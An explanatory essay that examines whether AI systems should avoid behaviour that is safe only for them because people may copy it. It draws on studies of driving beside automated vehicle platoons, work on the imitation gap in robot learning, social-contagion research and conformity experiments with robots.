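# Should AI systems behave differently because humans will imitate them?

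## What the question is and where it arises

AI systems can do some things safely that people cannot. A computer driving a car reacts faster than a human driver, and a program that writes code can go back within seconds and run a test it skipped. People see these systems at work and may copy them without having the abilities that made the behavior safe. Whether designers should therefore change how an AI system behaves is a question in AI safety, though much of the evidence comes from traffic psychology and from research on how people learn from one another.

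The clearest case comes from traffic. A platoon is a line of electronically linked vehicles that follow one another much more closely than drivers normally do. Researchers measure the spacing as time headway, the number of seconds between one car passing a point and the next car passing it. In simulated platoons the headway can be as short as 0.3 seconds, which is about eight metres at 100 kilometres an hour. Linked vehicles can hold that gap because they brake together, whereas a person needs longer than 0.3 seconds to start braking. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), thirty people followed a car on a simulated motorway with platoons in the traffic around them. They followed more closely when the platoon beside them had 0.3-second gaps than when it had 1.4-second gaps, and they spent more time below one second, which the researchers took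 as the safety threshold. The added risk came from how people drove beside the platoon, not from a failure in the platoon itself.

The question is whether behaviour that is safe for an AI system can be wrong because of what people will do after seeing it. We usually judge a machine by counting its own crashes and errors. A platoon of automated vehicles that never touched another vehicle would pass that test, even if drivers beside it copied it and began following other vehicles too closely. Its designer might reply that those drivers could have kept their distance, and that we do not normally blame one road user for another's tailgating.

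The question arises when an act is safe for an AI only because the AI is more able than the people who might copy it. If the act is dangerous even when the AI does it, that is reason enough to change it, whether or not anyone is watching. The question also doesn't arise when copying does people good. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which players had ten moves to collect as many points as possible in a network where each link won or lost points. The best route began with losses, which people tend to avoid, and in the groups without a machine only one participant in 600 discovered it. A learning program found it in under five minutes, and people who watched the program's moves could then learn it. The program was far better than people at finding the route, but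 anyone could follow it once shown, at no extra risk, so the difference in ability was not enough to raise the question.

### Terms

Brinkmann and colleagues use "demonstrator" for the player whose moves others watch. Here the demonstrator is an AI system, and the observer is a person who sees its behaviour and may copy it. A demonstrator need not intend to teach. For example, a platoon demonstrates a 0.3-second gap between vehicles just by driving past.

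An *ability gap* is a difference between demonstrator and observer that makes the same act safer for the demonstrator. The difference can be in speed, as with the platoon, in information, as when a linked vehicle receives a braking signal without seeing brake lights, or in the ability to catch errors or recover from them. A coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision) takes little risk in deleting a file that it can restore in a second, but a beginner with no backup who types the same command may lose a week's work. The *human-safe version* of a task is the way of doing it that would still be safe if a person of ordinary ability copied it. For a platoon, that means leaving a gap that a driver could hold, which gives up the close spacing that is one of the main reasons to form a platoon.

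*Imitation* means doing something because one has seen another do it. *Behavioural contagion* is the broader term for a behaviour spreading from one agent to others through exposure, whether or not they are aware of it. *Carry-over* is a change in a person's behaviour that lasts after the AI has gone. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports carry-over from a picture-guessing game. The 496 participants played with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, and with no chatbot present, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Gouy and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their drivers and did not find it,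 as the short gaps in one drive did not affect the next. Contagion without carry-over is the milder problem, since it puts people at risk only while the machine is present.

Saying "mug" is harmless. The experiment, like the network game, shows copying where there is no ability gap, and neither can show by itself that copying an AI is dangerous.

### What imitation is not

Much of the research on how AI changes people concerns effects other than imitation. These effects are easily confused with imitation because in each case a person does worse around a machine, and the cause can't be identified from a count of mistakes or near misses alone. The cause matters because a remedy for one effect may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

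Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when one should not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-generated code that contains a security hole. This programmer has used the AI's output without repeating anything the AI did. It would be imitation if the programmer, working alone a month later, wrote the same hole by hand after seeing it in the AI's code. Many researchers define overreliance by the AI's mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. On that definition, a system that made no errors would end overreliance, but the platoon problem would remain, because a 0.3-second gap is not an error for the platoon.

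Deskilling is the loss of a skill through leaving the work to a machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that helps to spot growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, when they worked without the AI, they did so in 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a change in the patients, and Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Even if the Polish doctors did get worse at finding adenomas, it is more likely that they got out of practice at looking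 than that they imitated the AI, which had no habit of overlooking growths for them to copy.

An AI can persuade people by giving them reasons, without doing anything they could imitate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot slip arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into ordinary conversations. Each participant was assigned arguments against their existing view. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. I think it would be a mistake to conclude from the first figure that people are hard to influence without their noticing, and so unlikely to copy AI, because 40% of the people assigned to the covert arguments never saw one, as the subject did not come up. By contrast, people can see how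 an AI writes or drives whenever it does so.

People also exploit cautious machines. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes ahead of driverless Waymo taxis at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows they will stop. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, studied this kind of exploitation in games played for money. Participants in the United States cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Participants in Japan treated the two alike. The Austin driver is not imitating the taxi, since she does the opposite of what it does. If Waymo made its cars even more careful to set a good example, she would have more chances to cut in.

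### How people come to see what AI does

The most public way for people to pick up an AI system's behavior is by sharing a road with it. Waymo's cars already carry passengers in several American cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Other road users see how these cars move, but not the sensors and software that let them move that way. The cars' behavior can also change. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that cars which used to let everyone else go first at a junction had begun to push ahead and bend traffic laws. A company that can make its cars more or less assertive has some control over the example they set.

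Programmers see AI behaviour when they read code that an agent has written, but the code may not show which checks the agent ran or how quickly it could have undone a mistake. Similarly, an AI's short answer may rest on a lot of work that the system did not display, and a student who takes that answer as a model of how to think will miss the hidden work.

Imitation is closest to overreliance when people take advice from an AI. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI is relying on it. If the doctor later assesses a similar patient without the AI and makes the error it would have made, the doctor has adopted the AI's way of judging.

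Some people copy an AI without ever having seen it. In the network game, each group had five generations of players, each learning from the one before, and the machines played only in the first. In 9 of the 15 groups that began with machines, players in every later generation used the machine's strategy, though from the third generation on they had only people to learn from. The players were told to watch and repeat a demonstrator's moves, so the result is weak evidence of how often people copy by choice, but it does show that a machine's strategy can persist after the machine is gone. When choosing whom to learn from, 86.7% of participants picked the demonstrator with the highest score. That is sensible as long as the demonstrator's method also works for the learner, which it won't when there is an ability gap. A warning from the manufacturer would not help much either, since it would probably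 reach only the first observers.

### Why scale matters

Reckless human drivers set bad examples too, but relatively few people see each one, and the next driver they see may be careful. An AI model shows the same pattern to everyone who uses it. Yakura and colleagues describe chatbots as many voices collapsed into one, supplied by a handful of companies, and note that ChatGPT alone had over 100 million users within two months of its release. If, hypothetically, one observer in ten thousand copies a risky habit, then a person whom 2,000 others watch in a year will most likely have no imitators, while a model with 100 million users will have 10,000.

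People who imitate AI will also resemble one another. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with AI help had less varied ideas and converged on similar phrasings, even after they no longer had the AI. When many people pick up the same bad habit, fewer people with different habits are left to notice it.

Exposure alone does not guarantee any of this. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) point out that even a weak influence from machines can cascade as people pass it on, but their experiment found little sign of this. They used accounts that looked either human or automated to give awards to randomly chosen Reddit users. The awards made recipients no more active and drew no more response from others, though an award gives people little to imitate. Contagion can also reverse. Yakura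 and colleagues tracked "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used often, in unscripted science and technology podcasts. Its use rose to about 44% above the level they estimated for a world without ChatGPT, then fell to 15% below it, around the time a new model became free and the public learned to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing. Scale also lets designers correct a model's behaviour everywhere with one update, which no one can do for a population of drivers.

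### The order of the judgement

A designer or regulator first needs to know whether there is an ability gap between the AI and the people who might copy it, because without one, imitation is no reason to change the AI's behavior. The word "delve" spread widely, but it is as safe for a person to use as for a chatbot. The platoon does involve an ability gap, so the next question is whether people copy it rather than rely on it or take advantage of it. In simulators, at least, people do copy it.

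How much harm follows is a separate, harder question. Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013), in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, found that drivers next to a platoon of vehicles 0.3 seconds apart came very close to the smallest gap they felt safe with, but did not go below it. This reduces their safety margin, and may or may not lead to crashes. If it does, someone has to decide whether the burden belongs with the platoon's operator or with the driver in the next lane, who can brake. It is worth comparing responses only after that decision, weighing the drawbacks of options such as a longer gap, a separate lane or a warning to other drivers against those of leaving the platoon as it is.

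## Working out whether an action is safe only for the AI

To check whether an action is safe only for an AI system, a designer can list what the action's safety depends on, identify which of those things a human observer lacks, and work out what would happen if the observer copied the action without them. The last step matters because many differences in ability are harmless. For example, a self-driving car can see behind itself without turning round, but a driver doesn't need that ability to safely copy the way the car stops at a red light.

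For most actions, five questions will produce the list:

1. How soon must whoever does this respond when something changes?
2. What information does the AI use that an observer cannot see?
3. What share of its own mistakes does the AI catch before they do harm?
4. How long does the AI take to undo a mistake that gets through?
5. How many attempts does the AI get?

Observers often see only the attempt that worked, so they can easily forget how many the AI made. Suppose a kind of quick fix to a program works 30% of the time. An agent that can try ten independent fixes, and can tell whether one has worked, will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A programmer who copies the method but has time for only one attempt will succeed 30% of the time.

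Whether an action is safe only for the AI depends on who is watching. An experienced programmer with a good set of automated tests has much of what makes the action safe for the AI, while a beginner has very little of it. A designer who can't know who will be watching has to assume a person of ordinary ability.

### Following a car at 0.3 seconds

In the driving case, simple mechanics gives the answer. Two cars travel at the same speed *v*, with a time headway of *h* seconds, so the distance between them is *hv*. The front car brakes to a stop at a steady rate *a*, which takes it *v*²/2*a* metres. The follower brakes at the same rate, but only after a reaction time *r*, in which it covers *rv* metres at full speed. It therefore needs *rv* + *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. The braking distances cancel, and the distance between the cars once both have stopped is

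*hv* + *v*²/2*a* − (*rv* + *v*²/2*a*) = (*h* − *r*)*v*.

If the reaction time is longer than the headway, this distance is negative, so the cars have collided. They also can't collide earlier and still end up apart, because the follower starts braking later and brakes no harder. It is therefore never the slower car, and the distance between them only shrinks until both have stopped. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a similar step to work out a safe following distance for automated vehicles. With equal speeds and equal braking, the follower avoids a collision only if the headway is at least as long as the reaction time.

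At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a headway of 0.3 seconds is 9 metres. Suppose the front car brakes at 6 m/s². A follower that reacts in 0.1 seconds stops with (0.3 − 0.1) × 30 = 6 metres to spare. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the front car has slowed by 6 × 1.5 = 9 m/s before the driver brakes, and the gap has shrunk by ½ × 6 × 1.5² = 6.75 metres, to 2.25 metres. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the driver keeps closing at 9 m/s (about 32 km/h) and hits the front car at that relative speed a quarter of a second later.

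A reaction time of 1.5 seconds may be too pessimistic. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* reports that experts who reconstruct accidents use braking reaction times of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, object to any fixed figure. In recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, they found that drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the car ahead started to grow quickly enough in their view, and sooner in more urgent situations. Drivers can also brake harder than the car in front. For a range of reaction times, the table gives the braking a follower would need to avoid a collision. The required braking is 6 + *c*²/2*d*, where *c* is the closing speed and *d* is the distance left when the follower starts to brake.

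| Reaction time | Distance left when the follower brakes | Result with equal braking | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9.0 m | stops 6 m clear | 6 m/s² is enough |
| 0.8 s | 7.1 m | hits at 4.8 m/s | 7.6 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 6.0 m | hits at 6.0 m/s | 9.0 m/s² |
| 1.3 s | 3.9 m | hits at 7.8 m/s | 13.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 2.3 m | hits at 9.0 m/s | 24 m/s² |

At a 0.3-second headway, a driver who reacts quickly and brakes very hard can therefore avoid a crash, but a slightly slower one can't. De Winter, Saffarian and Senders (2022), in *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, found a similar result in a simulator, where full braking gave about 10 m/s². Twelve drivers followed a car at 0.5 seconds, a gap that some motorway drivers already keep, and the car ahead sometimes braked at 6.5 m/s². The drivers hit it in 16% of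 trials when its brake lights worked and in 30% when they did not. When the screens also went blank for 0.4 seconds and the drivers had to wait before braking, they hit it in 67%. They could not make up the lost time by braking harder, because their brakes were already at the limit. These drivers were alert and knew that the car ahead would brake at some point, whereas a driver beside a platoon would not know that.

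The platoon's advantage comes from its radio messages as well as its speed, and each vehicle's controller allows for the delay before its engine and brakes respond. Even so, a gap of 0.3 seconds is difficult to achieve. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, describe it as the smallest time gap that, to their knowledge, anyone has demonstrated with real vehicles of different types. A driver in the next lane may attribute the short gap to quick reflexes or good brakes.

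### Catching mistakes

In other cases the AI is no better than a person at the task itself, but is better at finding out what went wrong. Imagine a coding agent that makes many quick edits without reviewing each one, because it runs tests afterwards. All the numbers here are invented. The agent and a person who copies its way of working both slip in 10% of their edits. The agent catches 95% of its slips, while the person, who has fewer tests and runs them less often, catches 50%. The share of edits in which a slip escapes is

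- for the agent, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%;
- for the person, 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

The person writes code as well as the agent but lets through ten times as many slips, so anyone who compared only their first drafts would miss the gap in ability. If slips are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a job of 20 edits is about 10% for the agent and 64% for the person.

The slip rate cancels out of the comparison, leaving the share of slips that each misses, 5% for the agent and 50% for the person. Differences in recovery time multiply that gap. If the agent can undo an escaped slip in a minute and the person needs an hour, the expected loss per edit is 0.3 seconds for the agent and three minutes for the person, or 600 times as much. The real figures will differ, and some of the gap may come from the tools. Most of it would disappear if the person ran the same tests and could undo changes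 in the same way, whereas no tool gives a driver a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

### Actions with no relevant ability gap

Sometimes the five questions reveal no relevant gap between the AI and a person. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database, for example, can't undo that any more than a person can. People may also credit a machine with an ability it lacks, so the ability needs checking. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, which uses a car's own sensors to keep its distance, may not react faster than a human driver. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in commercial systems whose shortest headway setting was a little over one second. *An empirical response time analysis for automated vehicles systems* (2021) likewise found that these systems did not respond significantly faster than human drivers, and that responses were much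 quicker only where vehicles also communicated with one another.

By the condition derived above, a cruise controller that responded that slowly in an emergency would not be safe at its shortest setting, and a driver who copied the gap would be at less risk than one relying on the controller. In practice, the driver using cruise control is supposed to be watching and ready to brake. Still, if the short setting is a problem, it affects the cruise control's own users first.

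Other driving habits are worth copying. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites studies in which automated vehicles kept larger gaps to the vehicle ahead than human drivers did.

### The imitation gap in robot learning

Researchers who train robots and software by imitation have formalized a version of this problem. They often train an "expert" program on information that the finished product won't have, such as the exact position of every obstacle, and then train a "learner" to copy the expert using camera images instead. A human expert can also have information that the learner lacks. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from people but lacks their sense of touch.

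The term "imitation gap" comes from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for the difference between what an expert does and what a learner ends up doing when it copies the expert as well as it can. The paper illustrates the gap with a game in which a player chooses among *N* doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the player can learn by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A learner who copies the expert can't see why the choice of door changes, so it learns to open an unlocked door at random. Its average reward is then −2(*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), which is about −0.67 with four doors and −1.56 with ten. Entering the code would give 1 every time,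 but the learner never sees the expert do it.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general result behind this example. Let *S* be the true situation and *o* the part of it that the learner can see. The learner's best copy of the expert is then

π_copy(*o*) = E[π_expert(*S*) | the learner sees *o*],

which is the expert's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look the same to the learner. More practice at copying does not help, because the average is already the closest match. The average may also be something the expert would never do. In another of their examples, an expert that can see a distant goal walks straight to it, while its short-sighted copier, which has seen the expert go left half the time and right half the time, chooses a direction at random at every step. It would do better to pick one direction and keep going.

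Copying may preserve the wrong part of an expert's behaviour. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, studied image models that had learned to copy an expert with a magnified view of the relevant part of each picture. The copies learned the expert's confidence but didn't have its magnified view. They answered yes to false claims about a picture 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. The original model had used its zoom tool on every question, while the copies used it on between 7% and 59% of them. The expert had never needed to zoom, so its examples didn't show the copies how to do so. A person who copied an AI's quick, assured answers might drop checks in the same way, though this experiment involved only software.

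A designer can also train the expert to act in ways the learner can copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a maze where the expert could tell the safe path from lava and the learner could not. An ordinary expert went through the maze, and learners that copied it failed. The researchers then penalised the expert in training for actions the learner could not predict. It began to walk round the maze instead, and the learner followed it to the goal in every test. The detour is equivalent to the human-safe version of an action. The method helped less in a harder task, flying a drone past pillars, where it raised the learner's success rate from 38% to 46% while the experts succeeded over 98% of the time. *RAIL* (2026) goes further and lets the expert act only on information that the learner can also recover. Both methods require someone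 to specify what the learner can see, just as chess engines built to play alongside weaker partners require someone to specify the partner's skill.

### How copying errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner that copies almost perfectly can still fail at a long task, because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations that the expert also encounters. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and may go wrong at every remaining step. In a task of *T* steps, it has *T* chances to make the first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps, so the expected number of extra bad steps can be as high as *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1%, that is up to 4 in a task of 20 steps and up to 16 in a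 task of 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks do behave this badly, and they describe a remedy. The learner attempts the task, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers as well. The extra loss is then at most about *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake adds only one bad step, the 20-step task now has an expected 0.2 bad steps and the 40-step task 0.4.

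In terms of the five questions, *u* measures how well the expert can recover. A small *u* is not enough, because the learner must also have seen what recovery looks like. An agent that rarely gets into trouble, or recovers where nobody can see, gives people little chance to learn how to recover.

### Where people differ from robots

These results rest on assumptions that fit people only loosely. The learner in the doors game copies the expert everywhere and ignores its own rewards, and the *T*² result allows for a learner that, once off course, keeps making mistakes until the end. A person who lost money behind three doors in a row would probably stop and think. Weihs and colleagues' solution has the learner imitate only where it can reproduce the expert's choice, and learn from rewards everywhere else. Sensible people already do something like this if they realise the expert knows something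 they don't.

People also adapt to their own limits. In the simulator study reported in *Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation*, 53 drivers tended to leave a longer headway while texting than when undistracted. Drivers in De Winter and colleagues' study made up for braking late by braking harder. When the car ahead slowed gently, this kept them at a safe distance even after a two-second delay.

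A person can also ask for reasons. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) models teaching as an exchange in which students ask about features the teacher has overlooked, and the teacher infers from their responses what the students can and cannot see. A programmer can have this kind of exchange with a coding agent by asking why it skipped a test, but a driver cannot have one with a passing platoon.

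Fear is another safeguard, since people stop doing things that scare them. The drivers beside Gouy and colleagues' platoon closed up only to the smallest gap that felt safe. But fear may come too late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 occasions on real roads when a driver took over from an assistance system while still closing on the car ahead. In 78.5% of them, the time left before a collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, on average. These drivers had already seen the problem, yet they needed four times the headway of the closest platoons before the time left began to rise.

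Fear also depends on being able to see the danger. A driver can see when the car ahead is too close, but a programmer who skips a test feels nothing unusual, and if the error shows up weeks later, they may never connect it with the habit. So the robot results are probably a better guide to copying in work where mistakes stay hidden than to copying on the road.

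## Finding out whether people copy what machines do

An AI system's dangerous example does harm only if people follow it. It is hard to tell whether they do, because people who spend time around a machine can come to act like it without copying it.

### What a convincing test needs

Comparing people who use an AI system with people who don't can make it look as if users are copying the system when they aren't. Suppose a company suspects that programmers who work with a coding agent start to skip tests because the agent does. In this invented example, half of the programmers are impatient and have always skipped 60% of their tests, while the patient half have always skipped 20%. Of the impatient programmers, 80% use the agent, compared with 40% of the patient ones, so impatient people make up two thirds of the users but only a quarter of the non-users. The users therefore skip 47% of their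 tests and the non-users 30%, although nobody has copied the agent.

If the company had randomly chosen who worked with the test-skipping agent, both groups would contain about the same share of impatient people, and a large difference between them would have to come from the agent. Both groups must also do the same kind of work in the same weeks. A deadline makes everyone skip tests, so a company that compared only the weeks before and after the agent arrived could mistake the deadline's effect for the agent's. It helps to add a third group who watch a human colleague skip tests, because the agent may set no worse an example than people already set for each other.

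The researchers should measure what people do without the machine's help. Code that a programmer accepted from the agent shows the agent's habits whether or not the programmer has picked them up, so only code that the programmer wrote alone should count. Some of that code should date from after the company has taken the agent away, to show whether the habits persist.

A lasting change does not prove imitation, though. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People who believed their choices would help to train an AI refused more unfair offers, and they kept doing so later when no AI was involved. They had no AI behaviour to imitate, since they were trying to set an example for the AI.

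To rule out effects of this kind, a study has to show that people move towards the particular thing the machine did. Yakura and colleagues did this in their picture-guessing game by having the chatbot say "mug" to some participants and "cup" to others. The game was otherwise the same for both groups, so any later difference in the words they preferred was due to the chatbot's choice of word.

### Why resemblance in the field is weak evidence

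People see most AI behaviour outside experiments, without being randomly assigned to see it. Researchers who study how behaviour spreads among friends have long faced the same difficulty. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. But they may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both liked roller-coasters and share an unrecorded taste for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer for both. An onlooker would see much the same thing in each case, but restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

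Shalizi and Thomas prove that if the trait that draws people together goes unrecorded, observation alone can't separate homophily (similar people forming ties) from contagion (people influencing each other) without strong extra assumptions. If Ian and Joey are friends because they both like thrills, what Joey did yesterday is evidence of Ian's taste for thrills, which affects what Ian does today. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him, and controlling for Ian's past behaviour does not remove the problem.

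One proposed way to tell influence from shared taste uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared taste might be expected to show up equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found the asymmetry, which can arise when the people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them. Similarly, a resemblance between drivers and automated cars need not come from the cars, even if drivers see the cars and the cars don't copy drivers. Companies choose which cities get driverless cars first, and drivers in those cities may have been different to begin with.

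Shared surroundings can also make it look as though people are copying machines. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this problem environmental confounding, in which people with ties to one another also tend to be exposed to the same things. Drivers near a fleet of automated cars use the same roads at the same rush hours as the fleet, and heavy traffic can make all of them follow the car ahead more closely.

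An analysis of the Framingham Heart Study found that people were more likely to become obese if a friend, sibling or spouse had, and researchers have argued ever since about whether obesity spreads that way. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* recounts the dispute and cites a study of a social media app that people seemed to be adopting from their contacts. Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, could account for at least half of the adoptions.

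Researchers can sometimes use the weather in place of random assignment. In *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, Aral and Nicolaides (2017) used records of about 1.1 million people who logged their runs on a shared network over five years. Rain in one city keeps some runners at home but doesn't directly affect their friends in a dry city. If those friends also run less on those days, they are probably influenced by the runners who stayed home. The study found that running did spread between friends, and that less active runners influenced more active ones but not the reverse, so people do not always follow the better performer.

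An AI company could produce similar evidence on purpose. When it changes how closely its self-driving cars follow other traffic, it could release the update to cities in a random order and check whether human drivers change how closely they follow first in the cities that get the update first.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Brinkmann and colleagues' network game had random assignment, a control group without machines, and a test of what people did after the machines were gone. Its 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human, and in the other 15, learning programs took three of the eight places in the first generation.

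Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. A player who always took the highest-scoring link available could score at most 2,000 points (10 × 200). A player who accepted three losses of 50 at the start reached a part of the network where links were worth 400, and could finish with 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

From the second generation on, each player first tried two networks alone. The researchers then showed the player the average scores of five randomly drawn members of the previous generation and asked them to choose one to learn from. They said that some of the five might be machines but did not say which. The player watched a replay of the demonstrator's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network without help. The replays had equal pauses between moves so that players could not identify a machine by its speed. After four rounds of this, the player solved four new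 networks alone, and those solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

In the second generation, 90% of players in the mixed populations chose to learn from a machine. Nine of those 15 populations kept the machine's strategy throughout. In the other six, at least one person learned it from the machines, but it died out before the end. Fourteen of the 15 human-only populations never found it. Players who learned directly from the first generation scored about 405 points more per network in the mixed populations than in the human-only ones. In the last generation, whose members had never seen a machine play, the advantage was still about 229 points. The researchers traced who had learned from whom and found that every player in the last generation of the mixed populations had learned from a machine through a chain of earlier players.

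The players used the strategy on networks they had never seen, so they had not merely memorised moves. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of them also described the strategy in writing, although the researchers did not pass these notes on.

### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine can permanently change how people solve a problem only under three conditions:

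- People would be unlikely to find the strategy for themselves.
- People can learn the strategy and pass it on.
- People can see that the strategy works better than what they do now.

The first two were hard to satisfy together in pilot versions of the game. People discovered simple strategies without any machine, but they could not learn or pass on strategies that required a long, exact series of moves.

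The researchers also simulated 20 generations of 20 agents, adding five "machines" early on. The simulated humans had ten tries each and were strongly biased towards the worse strategy, while the machines had between 1,000 and 100,000 tries. When the machines explored more, the population could end up using harder strategies. But a strategy did not spread or last if it was difficult to transmit, or if rewards were so noisy that agents could not tell who had done well.

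These are conditions for people to adopt a new discovery, but a risky habit need not meet the first. Drivers don't need a machine to show them that they can follow closely. A machine could still make a familiar risk look normal, or safer than people had thought. Many risky shortcuts easily meet the other two conditions. Skipping a test is simpler to learn than opening with three deliberate losses, and the time it saves is obvious.

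### What a high score conceals

Brinkmann and colleagues' game had no ability gap between machines and people, so it can't show that copying a machine harms anyone. It also rewarded players for picking the highest scorer. A score shows how well a method worked for the demonstrator, but not how much of the result came from speed, hidden information or the ability to fix mistakes.

In a version of the game where the links worth 400 points stayed open for only a tenth of a second, the machines would still score 2,650, and most players would presumably still choose them. The players would then give up 150 points at the start and find the good links closed. Because each player tries the network alone and sees the result, the strategy would probably disappear within a generation.

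People get no such correction from an act that usually goes well. Suppose that skipping a certain check leads to disaster once in a thousand times. A person who skips it a hundred times has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no disaster, and saves time each time. If no disaster happens, that person has a better record than careful colleagues, so newcomers who learn from the best performer will learn from someone with the bad habit. Choosing by score helped a good strategy survive in the original game, but it can also help a dangerous one survive where harm is rare.

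The game also does not show how people would respond to a demonstrator they knew was a machine. The researchers hid this, but a driver can often recognise an automated car, and a programmer knows when a colleague is a coding agent.

### Adults, children and robots

People may be less willing to go along with a machine if they know it is one. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Children conform, adults resist*, using a procedure devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A group judges which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but everyone except the real participant is working with the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all name the same wrong line before the participant speaks. In Asch's original experiment, participants followed the group in 32% of those rounds.

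Vollmer and colleagues had 20 adults do the task alone, 20 with three other people, and 20 with three humanoid robots. The robots were 58 centimetres tall, blinked, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The human group made participants less accurate, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect on adults.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 22 with the robots and 21 alone. In rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with them made more mistakes than the children working alone. Of those mistakes, 74% matched the robots' answer, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random between the two wrong lines. In the six rounds where the robots were right, the children with robots did no worse than the others, so distraction didn't explain the extra mistakes.

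The children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also had no group of children facing other children, so it can't show whether robots sway a child more or less than classmates do. With 20 adults in each group, it could easily have missed a small effect on them.

Other experiments with adults have had conflicting results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts one by Brandstetter and colleagues, in which adults did not conform to robots, with one by Salomons and colleagues, in which they did. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) describes another in which adults tended to go along with a single robot. People may also be more open to influence when they are only watching. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites an experiment in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they saw a robot persuade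 another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly.

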